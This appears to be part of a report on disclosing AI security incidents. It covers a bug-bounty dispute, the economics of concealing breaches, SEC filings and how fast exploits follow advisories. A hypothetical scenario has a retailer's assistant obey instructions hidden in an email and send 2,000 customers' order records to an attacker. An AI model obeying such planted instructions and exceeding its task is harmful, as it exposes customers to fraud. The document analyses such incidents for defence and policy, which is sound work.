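Outsiders made a similar discovery at RubyGems, a site that distributes free software. 凤凰网 reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's staff did not realise their own AI was responsible until a safety group called the Nightingale Collective found the activity. Outside researchers can look in places a company has not thought to check, and they need no permission to publish. But they lack the operator's records, so they often cannot tell why an agent acted as it did. METR's team did have detailed evidence of the agents' reasoning, but only for the weeks that OpenAI had selected.

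### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's researchers had reached some of Anthropic's sensitive internal data. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government agencies and companies. Cathedral's researchers had used AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme and got in through another supplier's software. Anthropic's AI models were not the target, so this was an ordinary security test of an AI company, not an AI security incident. The case still shows that a tester and a company can agree on most of the facts but disagree about what they mean.

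The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), based on reporting by The Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral said its agents found a way in after less than twelve hours, and that it reached meeting records, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had seen some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, AI system code or model weights.

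The two companies disagreed about how serious this was. Cathedral presented its finding as a warning to American business and evidence that defences lag far behind what attackers can now do. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It added that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The twelve hours and the several days can both be accurate, depending on when the count starts. The shorter figure was better for selling security tools, and it was also the one used in the headlines, including *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

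Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft at the newspaper's request and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside software is a risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view deserves more weight than either company's, though he too was working from Cathedral's draft.

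Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral answered that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Outsiders cannot settle this without the programme's rules and a complete log of the test. A safe harbour normally covers only testers who follow the rules. If the company alone decides afterwards whether a tester did so, the safe harbour offers little protection to someone with an embarrassing finding. But the company also needs to know exactly what a tester touched, because otherwise it cannot tell research from a criminal intrusion.

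The flaw was also harder to handle because it was in a supplier's software. Anthropic can invite people to attack its own systems, but it cannot normally give permission to attack a supplier's product. Anthropic switched the software off until the supplier confirmed a fix. The supplier's other customers needed the same warning, but a bounty programme run by one customer is not designed to reach them.

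### What researchers would share

Researchers would share nearly everything with the maker, including the inputs, the model version, how often the attack worked, and their planned publication date. They would also hand over a full log of the systems and records they touched, which protects them if the company later accuses them of going too far. The maker should see a draft in time to correct errors, but should have no right to delete criticism. Researchers may withhold some test prompts until they have checked that the fix works on prompts the maker has not seen.

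Researchers would tell each other about methods, failed attempts and attacks that might work on other models. They compete for credit, so they are more likely to share early if the first finder's name and date go on record before publication. They would also compare how companies treated them. For example, an evaluator negotiating with a provider could ask for at least the access that METR had, and for a say in the questions. Non-disclosure agreements can also prevent these comparisons, so METR's insistence on publishing its terms will help other investigators.

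The public needs less technical detail but more information about the circumstances. A useful publication would cover which products are affected, whether the maker has repaired them, what users should do, and when the researcher reported the flaw and the maker replied. It would leave out users' private data and any instructions that would mainly help attackers. Researchers would also disclose who paid for the work, what they sell and whether the maker could edit the text.

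## What disclosure costs a company and why silence can pay

Companies say that when they disclose a security incident, customers leave, lawyers sue and the share price falls. Critics reply that concealment does a company more harm in the end, because the incident comes out anyway and the company then has to explain its silence too. Companies are comparing a disclosed incident with one that stays secret, while critics are comparing it with one that somebody else exposes. Which comparison is more realistic depends on how often concealed incidents come out, and there is little good evidence on that.

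### A report that benefits everyone except its author

Suppose the retailer whose AI assistant leaked order records is deciding whether to publish a report. Publishing would cost it $4 million in lost business, legal fees and staff time, but would bring it advice and faster repairs worth $1 million. Thirty other retailers run similar assistants, and each would save $0.3 million by blocking the same attack, for a total of $9 million. The 31 retailers together would be $6 million better off, but the one that published would lose $3 million, so it stays silent. Economists call this a free-rider problem because the other retailers would benefit from the report without paying for it.

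In a larger industry, more is lost when the retailer stays silent, but its decision doesn't change. With 300 peers instead of 30, the report would leave everyone together 87 million better off, and the retailer would still lose 3 million. Some of the retailer's loss may also be a gain for its competitors. If 2 million of the 4 million is profit from customers who switch to the other 30 retailers, the joint benefit is 8 million, not 6 million.

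If each peer paid the retailer 0.15 million for the report, the retailer would come out 1.5 million ahead and every peer would keep half its saving. But each peer would rather let the other 29 pay, and none can judge what the report is worth before reading it.

Another solution is a shared pool that only contributors may read. A retailer that joins still loses 3 million on its own report, but it gains 0.3 million from each report by another retailer. Ten of these reports exactly cover the loss, so joining is profitable once at least 11 others contribute. If all 31 retailers contribute, each is 6 million better off and none has a reason to leave. But the first to join an empty pool loses 3 million, so an industry can stay silent even though every company would prefer that all of them share. An organiser could solve this by getting twelve retailers to join on the same day, since each would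 then have eleven reports to read.

Real pools seldom have such strict rules. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013), a working paper on the body through which American financial companies share security information, concludes that the membership policies of many such alliances can lead to free-riding or no sharing. It proposes adding an insurance option to membership. Even a strict rule can fail if a company can gain entry with a report too vague to be useful, so someone has to check the quality of members' reports.

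The retailer may also worry about getting caught. If outsiders discover one in five concealed incidents, silence remains cheaper unless discovery would cost the retailer more than 15 million, because one fifth of 15 million equals the 3 million net cost of disclosure. If 4 million of that loss would have followed from disclosure anyway, the extra punishment for concealment has to exceed 11 million. Better detection lowers both thresholds. If outsiders discovered two in five, a total loss of more than 7.5 million would be enough. The retailer would have reason to disclose even without a penalty if it could give its peers the same warning for less than the 1 million it gains, for example by avoiding publicity.

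### Why companies may refuse to share even when it is free

The retailer stays silent because reporting costs it money. In the model in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), a company refuses to share information even though sharing costs it nothing.

The model has two companies. Each spends money on security until another dollar would reduce its expected losses by only one dollar. If a company shares what it learns, part of its spending protects its partner as well. In one of the formulas that Gordon and colleagues use, the chance of a breach is:

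1 / [(1 + own spending) × (1 + the part of the partner's spending that it shares)]

The table applies this formula to two invented companies, A and B, that would each lose 100 million dollars in a breach. A company that shares does so for three quarters of its security spending. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and total cost is security spending plus expected losses.

| Arrangement | A spends | A's chance of a breach | A's total cost | B's total cost |
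|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 9 | 10% | 19 | 19 |
| Both share | 4 | 5% | 9 | 9 |
| Only B shares | 2.6 | 3.6% | 6.2 | 19 |

Both companies do much better when both share, but A does better still if it stops sharing and B continues. Without A's help, B has to raise its spending from 4 million to 9 million, and A benefits from three quarters of that. Giving B the information costs A nothing, but it makes B spend less on work that was also protecting A. B can reason the same way. Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies that can choose how much to share will share nothing without some additional incentive.

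Companies also spend too little while sharing. With the figures in the second row, another dollar spent by A would save A one dollar and B about 94 cents, but A has no reason to count B's saving.

Sharing doesn't always make systems safer, either. In another of the paper's examples, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194% because the company cuts its own security spending by more than its partner's information can replace. The company still saves money overall, but its customers' data is slightly more likely to leak.

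Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of a sharing group for the other members' actual losses, and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the ideal amount on security. Each company would then care about its partners' losses as much as its own, and if everyone did share and spend this way, the charges and subsidies would balance on average. In practice, though, the group would have to verify every member's losses, which are among the facts a company with an embarrassing incident most wants to hide.

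The model also assumes that neither company gains when the other suffers a breach. Gordon and colleagues point out that a company that did gain would have another reason to withhold information. Competing retailers, for example, can gain when customers leave a breached rival.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modelled companies that compete for customers and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, security spending and sharing reinforce each other, so a company that does more of one has reason to do more of the other. Sharing helps the companies because customers buy more when they expect better security, and because the companies compete less fiercely on price. Rivals gain most from sharing when customers see their products as close substitutes, although one might expect such rivals to be the most secretive.

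The two models reach different results because their assumptions about sharing differ. Gordon and colleagues treat a partner's information as a replacement for a company's own work, while Gal-Or and Ghose assume that sharing affects demand. For AI incidents, this effect is plausible if one company's leak makes shoppers distrust every retailer's assistant, but weaker if they switch to a competitor. Customers should be wary of the second benefit, weaker price competition, because it means they pay more.

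### When silence counts as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that buyers and investors should assume the worst about anyone who withholds information, which would leave companies nothing to gain from silence. Suppose investors know that five companies have each had an incident, with losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million dollars, but not which company lost what. If all five stay silent, investors assume that each lost the average, 3 million. The companies that lost 1 million and 2 million then disclose, to avoid looking worse than they are. The average among the remaining three rises to 4 million, so the company that lost 3 million discloses, followed by the one that lost 4 million. Investors can then infer that the last company lost 5 million, even if it stays silent.

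This works only because investors know that all five companies have something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when investors don't know this, companies with bad news can gain by staying silent. Suppose there are five more companies that have had no incident but cannot prove it. The average loss across all ten is 1.5 million, so the company that lost 1 million still gains by disclosing. The average among the remaining nine is then about 1.6 million. The other four victims all lost more than that, so they keep quiet, and investors mistake them for companies with smaller problems or none. If there are a hundred companies and still only five incidents, the average is 0.15 million and nobody discloses.

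Dye's version predicts that companies will disclose mild incidents and hide serious ones, and that they will hide more when investors have little reason to suspect anything. It fits AI security incidents well because companies can easily miss them, so investors can infer very little from a company's silence.

But suspicion can rise quickly. After Anthropic and Meta disclosed the break-ins that happened during Irregular's tests, outsiders had good reason to wonder about Irregular's other clients.

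### Share prices after a breach

Researchers often estimate the cost of a breach by comparing a company's share price with the rest of the market in the days around the news. Early studies mostly found small losses that shrank over time. This is weaker evidence against the companies' complaint than it seems, because the studies relied almost entirely on attacks that companies had chosen to disclose. If Dye was right, those attacks were milder than the ones companies kept quiet.

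Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne therefore also looked for attacks that companies had hidden. Their study, summarised in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), covers 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider revealed it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. The table leaves out 86 attacks that the companies treated as too minor to matter.

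| | Company disclosed the attack | Company withheld it and outsiders revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Fall in share price over three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Fall over one month | 0.72% | 3.56% |
| Average severity, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Company's own estimate of the damage, as a share of its market value | 0.62% (19 cases) | 1.81% (13 cases) |

For a company worth 10 billion dollars, the monthly falls are equivalent to 72 million dollars for disclosed attacks and 356 million for withheld ones. Amir, Levi and Livne think that companies hid their worst attacks, so the larger fall mainly reflects greater damage rather than punishment for hiding it. Critics of concealment could instead take the fivefold gap as proof that honesty pays. The last two rows of the table support the damage explanation only weakly, because the difference in severity is small and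 damage estimates were available for only 32 attacks in the two groups. Amir, Levi and Livne also tried to separate the two effects statistically and still found a larger fall for withheld attacks, but some of the gap could easily be punishment.

The study doesn't show whether silence pays. If the same attack would cost a company 0.72% of its value when disclosed and 3.56% when exposed, silence would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below about 20%. But the hidden attacks were probably worse than the disclosed ones, so disclosing them would have cost more than 0.72%, and that threshold would be somewhat higher. Nobody can calculate the chance of exposure from these cases, because they don't include attacks that stayed secret.

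The researchers estimated how suspicious investors have to be before a company discloses an attack. In Dye's model, a company discloses when the damage is smaller than the markdown that investors apply to silence. That markdown is the probability that the company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage of a hidden attack. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss that companies will admit to, the largest is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by 3.56%, the average damage of a hidden attack, suggests that companies stay silent until investors think there is about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. This figure depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread.

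Companies that withheld information about attacks had weaker corporate governance and fewer financial analysts following them, an average of 10 compared with 14 for companies that disclosed. Both findings fit the idea that companies disclose more when somebody is likely to find out.

Amir, Levi and Livne suspect that companies usually stay silent because they fear lawsuits, even when they say an attack was too small to mention. But technology companies, which face a high risk of lawsuits, were more likely to disclose attacks. Companies that expect to be sued may disclose an attack so that they aren't also sued for concealing it.

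They also compared the roughly 300 attacks that listed companies disclosed in those years with the more than 20,000 data breaches Verizon counted in the US private sector. The gap suggests that listed companies hid some attacks, but it doesn't measure how many, because most American businesses are not listed and many breaches are trivial.

Silence can also benefit managers personally, even when the company would do better to disclose at once, because they can sell shares before the price falls. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies had withheld news of an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on such information where state law clearly required them to report attacks.

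A company that looks only at its share price in the first week may underestimate what an incident will cost. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, studied companies that disclosed a hack for the first time. Their shares fell as investors sold, and the reaction was brief, but the attacks affected company policies for up to five years. Most of the later costs probably come from the attack itself, not from disclosing it.

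### AI incidents in company filings

Two studies from late 2026 looked for AI incidents in the reports that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 entries in the AI Incident Database to 21 companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident. Companies described the specific incident in 4 cases and mentioned a related legal consequence in another 3. In 278 cases the filings had only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and in 22 the search found nothing related. To test the search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in full and found no missed disclosures.

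The few incidents that companies reported had usually affected their financial statements or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported a financial effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving unit, Cruise. The severity of harm to other people had no detectable effect on whether companies reported an incident, but seven cases are far too few to rule one out.

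*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents from three databases, using AI models to check whether the companies' filings mentioned the same type of risk before or after each incident. For half of the incidents, the filings did not. Companies had themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

The filings in that study covered security better than most subjects. System failures, a category that includes attacks on AI systems, show the change. In 2016–19, the filings never mentioned the type of risk involved in 61% of these incidents. In 2024–26, that share was 19%. But a company can warn about a type of risk without admitting that anything has happened. Meta's January 2026 annual report, for example, mentions prompt injection as something that might occur.

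Companies had also warned of the relevant risk in advance much less often when they had only used the AI system (24% of incidents) than when they had supplied it (58%). An investor in the retailer would therefore be less likely to find a warning about its assistant than an investor in a company that makes such assistants.

These figures don't measure secrecy, because every incident in the two studies was already public, and a company might have discussed it on its website or with the people affected. US law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident that is disastrous for a few hundred people can be too small to matter to investors in Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a missing report doesn't show that a company broke the law. Most of the incidents in both studies were not security incidents. Still, someone who relied on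 company filings to learn about attacks on AI would miss nearly all of them.

Some evidence suggests that warning investors in advance helps. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when companies had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk beforehand, or companies that give warnings may also handle incidents better. The finding concerns general warnings, not detailed reports of attacks.

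Investors also seem to mark down some companies for AI risk before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examined US companies outside the technology industry after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Over about two weeks, companies with poor ratings for managing environmental, social and governance risks did 4 percentage points worse than those with good ratings. The effect was strongest for companies that used AI heavily, and the ratings that mattered most included those for data privacy and security. These investors judged companies by their ratings, without knowing which had suffered an attack. Because a badly rated company is marked down whether or not it has had an incident, the markdown alone gives it little reason to report one.

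### From ordinary breaches to AI incidents

The free-rider problem applies to AI with little change, because it depends only on who bears the burden of reporting and who benefits. It may be worse in AI, since one report on a widely shared weakness can help very many companies. But a warning is less useful if nobody knows how to fix the weakness.

Model providers can profit from sharing more easily than deployers can. If the 30 companies that benefit from a warning are a provider's customers, the provider can recover some of their savings through renewed contracts. This gives it a reason to warn its customers privately, but much less reason to publish an account that its rivals can also use.

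The share-price figures apply less well to AI incidents. Attacks from 2010 to 2015 usually had a clear beginning and a countable number of stolen records, and companies had some idea of what repairs would cost. Chincholikar and Chawla note that AI incidents often have none of these features, and that several companies may share responsibility. US law now has a specific reporting rule for important cyberattacks, but it had no equivalent for AI incidents during the period they studied. Investors would probably find an AI incident harder to value, so they could react more or less strongly. A provider whose shares are not publicly traded has no daily share price to study.

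The chance of exposure probably differs most. Hackers who steal a database may advertise it, and banks notice when criminals use stolen cards. The retailer's customers cannot easily trace a fraudulent call to its assistant, so the retailer has a good chance of keeping the leak secret. A control incident is harder to hide because the organisation whose systems the agent entered has its own records, as Hugging Face did. None of these studies compares disclosed AI attacks with concealed ones, so it would be wrong to apply the figures of 0.72% and 3.56% to either kind of incident. The better-supported prediction is that companies will say least about the incidents outsiders are least able to detect, such as the leak through the retailer's assistant.

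## Which details can be released without helping attackers or exposing trade secrets

A company that reports an AI security incident can still leave out most of the useful details. It will usually argue that attackers would exploit them or that competitors would copy them. Each objection is valid for only some parts of a report, as a hypothetical incident shows.

### One leak and four groups

On 2 March, a researcher finds that assistants built on one provider's model obey instructions hidden in emails. She tells the provider and plans to publish after 60 days. The provider confirms the weakness and starts training the model to resist such instructions, but does not warn its customers because the fix isn't ready.

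On 2 April, an email with hidden instructions reaches a retailer's support assistant, which runs on the same model. The assistant can read the whole order database and email any address, and it sends the attacker the order records of 2,000 customers. Fraudsters start calling those customers. On 10 April, the retailer connects customers' complaints to the assistant's outgoing mail, switches the assistant off and phones the provider.

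The table sets out what each group would probably want. "Other deployers" are companies that run similar assistants.

| Field | Who wants it released | Who objects, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Other deployers, to check whether they use it; researchers | The provider, because readers may blame the model for the retailer's mistakes |
| System prompt | Researchers, to reproduce the attack | The retailer, because competitors could copy it and attackers could study it |
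| Malicious input | Researchers and other deployers, to test their own assistants | The provider and the retailer, because other attackers could reuse it |
| Root cause | Other deployers and researchers | Whichever company the cause points to |
| Access rights | Other deployers; the provider, because they show the retailer's part in the leak | The retailer, because they show carelessness and tell attackers what the assistant can reach |
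| Defences in place | Other deployers, to learn which ones failed | The retailer and the provider, because attackers would know what to get around |
| Harm | Customers and authorities | The retailer, because of lawsuits and lost business; some customers, if the details identify them |
| Date first known | Customers, the researcher and the retailer | The provider, because it had a month's warning |
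| Other systems at risk | Other deployers and their users | The provider, because customers may leave; deployers on the list, because attackers could use it to choose targets |

The number of customers affected and the date of the researcher's report would not help an attacker or a competitor. The companies object to releasing them because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and they should not present this as a security concern.

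Each company would also gladly publish facts that shift blame to the other: the 2 March date for the retailer, and the assistant's access to the whole database for the provider. Customers and other deployers need both facts, so neither company should write the report alone.

Some objections to releasing details no longer apply once the weakness is fixed. After the retailer has restricted the assistant to one customer's orders at a time, a description of its old access rights gives an attacker little help. The description is still useful to other deployers, because an attack usually carries over only to systems where the attacker has similar access. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of evasion attacks, which threaten only systems whose input data an attacker can reach. A deployer whose assistant never reads outside emails can therefore ignore this attack, but only if the report mentions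 how the instructions got in.

It is harder to decide whether to release the system prompt and the malicious email. That decision depends partly on how publication affects attackers, and the best measurements of this effect come from ordinary software.

### What publication did to attacks on ordinary software

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) is a study of attacks on 14 honeypots, decoy computers that exist only to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to a honeypot, so attacks on it are easy to recognise. The researchers chose 328 software flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Most of the flaws were public and had a patch (an update that repairs the flaw), some were public without a patch,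 and others were still secret at the time.

In a simple comparison with flaws that stayed secret, publication added 0.74 attacks a day per flaw on each computer. But this figure is the average of eight comparisons between one period and the next, and the average effect in the last five was roughly zero. A regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws put the increase at 0.11 attacks a day, which could easily be chance.

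Secrecy did not prevent attacks either. Secret flaws attracted an average of 0.55 attacks a day on each computer, compared with 0.45 for flaws that were public but had no patch. Most of the figure for secret flaws comes from a burst of attacks in the first period, so secret flaws were not necessarily more dangerous than public ones. Still, some attackers knew about flaws that most users had never heard of.

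Patches helped both attackers and defenders. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time, because a patch shows attackers which part of the software to examine. However, in the version of the analysis that accounted for timing, patching a flaw that was already public greatly reduced the number of attacks on it.

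Honeypots count attempted break-ins, not successful ones, and they provide no information about attacks aimed at a particular company. Publication could increase the number of attempts and still reduce the harm, because a warning lets owners protect themselves.

Disclosure may also make companies repair flaws sooner. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, which concluded that early disclosure led software makers to release patches earlier, and that they responded faster still when the disclosure came from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that analyses software engineering data, plotted that study's data and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. A plot alone can't settle the question, because the flaws that became public early may have been harder to fix. In a theoretical paper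 from 2004, Arora, Telang and Xu found that a deadline, as in coordinated disclosure, works better than either secrecy or immediate publication.

### From weeks to hours

Attackers can now exploit newly disclosed flaws much faster than before. On 17 March 2026, the developers of Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, published a security advisory about a flaw that let anyone run code on a Langflow server without a password. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the first attempt to exploit it came 20 hours later. Nobody had published working attack code by then, but the advisory named the vulnerable web address within the software and explained how an attacker's code could get in. Attackers worked out how to target the flaw from those details.

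Within hours of the advisory, the security company Sysdig had set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. The first visitors only checked whether the servers were vulnerable, but less than 25 hours after publication, another was copying passwords and keys from one of them. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that on 25 March, a week after the first attempt, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. A company that waited for this official confirmation would have acted too late.

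Attackers also exploited a flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. LiteLLM passes requests between a company's applications and its model providers, so it holds the keys to those services as well as users' prompts and the models' replies. An opinion piece, Manufacturing Business Technology's *Advisories are now exploit specs*, puts the time from disclosure to exploitation for Marimo, a programming notebook for AI work, at about half of Langflow's.

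These cases became news because they were fast, so comparing 20 hours with the old average of 40 days would be misleading. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports less alarming figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks. Of the flaws known to have been exploited in early 2026, attackers exploited about 23% on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. The number of early attacks had not grown as fast as the number of published flaws.

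The number of security flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Google counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the yearly rate. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and advisories into working attacks, and may find this easier than discovering new flaws.

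Defenders are much slower than attackers. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit. Sysdig puts the median for installing patches at about 20 days. The two figures probably cover different flaws and companies, but either one leaves weeks for an attacker who needs only a day. Sysdig recommends software that detects attacks in progress, which it also sells, but its timeline of the Langflow attacks is useful even without the product.

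Detailed advisories can help attackers, but leaving out the details would also have hurt Langflow's users. Sysdig advised anyone who could not update at once to block access to the vulnerable address. Users had to know the address to do that, and attackers used the same detail.

Withholding details also protects users less than it used to. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a software developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, from only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. Simon Willison, another developer, commented that this speed seems incompatible with the embargoes that open-source projects use while they prepare fixes. If attackers can do the same, a vague warning may help them nearly as much as a precise one while helping defenders less. When a patch can fix the flaw, it is usually best to prepare the patch quietly and quickly, then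 publish it with enough detail for users to protect themselves until they can install it.

### Weaknesses that nobody can fully repair

The flaws in Langflow and LiteLLM were ordinary programming mistakes in tools that people use with AI. The weakness in the retailer's assistant is partly in the model, which cannot reliably distinguish an email it should read from an instruction it should follow. The provider can train the model to resist more of the instructions contained in emails, but no patch can remove the weakness completely.

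The model that Arora and colleagues used to explain attackers' behaviour shows why this matters. In it, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

n × (1 − θ)

where n is the share of systems that have the flaw and θ (theta) is the share that their owners have repaired. If 60% of shops run the flawed software and half of them have installed the patch, an attempt succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker goes ahead if the expected gain from all the attempts is greater than the cost of making them and of obtaining a working attack. Publication tells more attackers about the flaw and makes working attacks cheaper to obtain. It also prompts owners to take precautions, which lowers n, or to install the patch, which raises θ.

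Attackers already know the general method of hiding instructions in emails, and writing an email costs almost nothing. Publishing the method again therefore tells them little that is new. No complete repair exists, but publication can still reduce the risk if it persuades deployers to change how they set up their assistants.

Suppose the provider's extra training stops 95% of malicious emails. An attacker who sends 100 different emails, each with an independent 5% chance of working, has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one through. But if the retailer lets the assistant read only the orders of the customer it is writing to, a successful email exposes one customer's records instead of 2,000. Bieringer and colleagues similarly argue that many defences do not make an AI system secure but can make an attack difficult enough that a weakness never leads to an incident.

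A fixed waiting period achieves little here. The researcher's 60 days would end on 1 May with the model still vulnerable to some hidden instructions. The provider could repeatedly ask for another 60 days, each time truthfully saying that the repair was incomplete. Meanwhile, the retailer would not know to restrict the assistant's access, which it could have done in an afternoon.

Coordinated disclosure works best when one maker has to repair one product, but a weakness shared by many models requires action from several providers and perhaps hundreds of deployers. If each company had a 1% chance of leaking a confidential warning during the waiting period, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with 10 companies and 87% with 200. Anyone who warns so many companies should assume that attackers will soon learn of the weakness.

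The provider should therefore have sent its customers a general warning within days of 2 March. It could have warned that assistants may obey instructions in emails, and advised customers to limit which records an assistant can read and where it can send them. This would have given attackers almost no new information. The researcher could have published the same advice herself and withheld her test emails.

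Delaying release still makes sense for some model weaknesses, such as a string of text that gets past nearly every safeguard but that the provider can block within days. It also makes sense for a truly new attack method, at least until providers have had a chance to respond. A provider that asks for more time should be able to name the change it is making and the date it expects to finish.

Whether to release the exact text of the April email is harder to decide. Attackers could reuse it, but they could also ask an AI model to write a hundred variations on the general method. Defenders could do that too, though an email that worked against a real company is better for testing than one they made up. The provider and other deployers' security teams should have the text, but the public doesn't need it.

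### Sharing the lesson without the model

The strength of the trade-secret objection depends on whose secret it is. The provider wants to protect its model's weights and training data, which may have been very expensive to produce, while the retailer wants to protect its system prompt and its customers' records. The records deserve the most protection, because the people in them did not choose to take part. The system prompt probably deserves the least, since someone who takes control of an assistant can often get it to repeat its instructions. If the attacker has already done that, withholding the prompt hides it only from competitors and researchers.

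An outsider who wants to repeat the attack exactly may need all of these. Bieringer and colleagues suggested, when they proposed their reporting form, leaving out the weights and keeping whatever helps readers understand the incident. Customers and most other deployers would lose nothing, but researchers would have to trust the company's explanation. The group's later position paper discusses several ways to give outsiders more evidence without sharing the original model.

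**Reproducing the root cause on a public model.** The retailer could build a small imitation of its shop with invented customers and a freely available model. If an email with hidden instructions makes the imitation send out records, other deployers can study the failure and test defences against it. This suits the retailer's incident well, because the main mistake was giving the assistant access to every order. But it works only if the public model has the same weakness. If the attack fails on the public model, the original model may still be vulnerable, and if it succeeds, it may do so for a different reason. Bieringer and colleagues say it is still an open research question how far even well-known attacks carry over to real systems.

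Companies could release harmful inputs in batches. If the retailer published its malicious email alone, people who had heard about the April leak could guess where it came from. That would be much harder if the email were one of 500 from forty companies. Researchers would also learn more from a large collection than from one example. But the companies would have to wait until they had enough inputs, and attackers could download the collection too. An input that worked because of one company's system prompt may fail everywhere else, and readers couldn't tell why without seeing the prompt.

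A provider could train and publish a separate model that has the same weakness but none of the confidential data, so that researchers can attack it instead. This could help when no public model behaves like the original. But the provider chooses the substitute, so it could publish one that makes the flaw look rarer or easier to fix, and outsiders could not compare it with the original. A substitute trained to imitate the original very closely may also pick up some of the information the provider meant to hide.

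A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else about it. The provider would first publish a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to specific model weights without disclosing them. It would then run the model on the malicious email and produce a proof that the committed weights gave the harmful answer. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model. The method can also keep the system prompt secret.

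Such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. It would show only that the model failed on this email, not why it failed, how often it fails or which defence would help. It also would not show that the committed model is the one the retailer's customers were using, so someone would have to check that separately. A proof could settle a dispute between the retailer and its provider about whether the model misbehaved, but other deployers would learn very little from it.

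Bieringer and colleagues propose that companies send their reports to a trusted, independent repository instead of to each other. Thirty-one retailers would need 465 separate relationships to share reports directly, but only 31 to share them through the repository.

The body could also make up for weaknesses in the other methods. Its staff could examine the original model in confidence and certify that a substitute has the same flaw, without naming the company. When individual reports were too sensitive, they could publish only totals and give selected researchers limited access to what they withheld. Because AI incidents may be frequent, Bieringer and colleagues want the reports to be machine-readable, so that computers can check them for gaps and contradictions on arrival.

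In the invented incident, the body might have received the researcher's report in March and the retailer's in April. It could then have recognised the same weakness in both and warned other deployers without waiting for either company to admit anything publicly.

Choosing who should run it is difficult. A national government could, but Bieringer and colleagues point out that MITRE, which manages the CVE catalogue, warned in April 2025 that its US government funding was about to run out. Insurance companies have a legitimate interest in the data and could pay for the work, but they could also raise the premiums of companies that report incidents, which would discourage reporting. Bieringer and colleagues prefer a body independent of governments and insurers, with regular audits to build trust.

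Even with audits, the largest risk would be that hackers target the repository, because it would hold details of hundreds of unrepaired weaknesses. The repository should therefore avoid collecting secrets it doesn't need to hold, such as model weights, and examiners should inspect these on the company's computers where possible. That would reduce the damage from a theft, but the examiners would depend on the company to show them the right model.

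AI agents make all five methods harder to use. An agent's behaviour depends on the tools it can reach, the other agents it interacts with and what it has read. Bieringer and colleagues know of no reporting procedure that captures all this. Reproducing an agent's failure may require a copy of much of the company's internal network, which contains far more secrets than a system prompt. For such incidents, a detailed record of what the agent read and did, with personal data removed, may be the best evidence a company can realistically share.

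## Whether reports should be protected from courts and regulators

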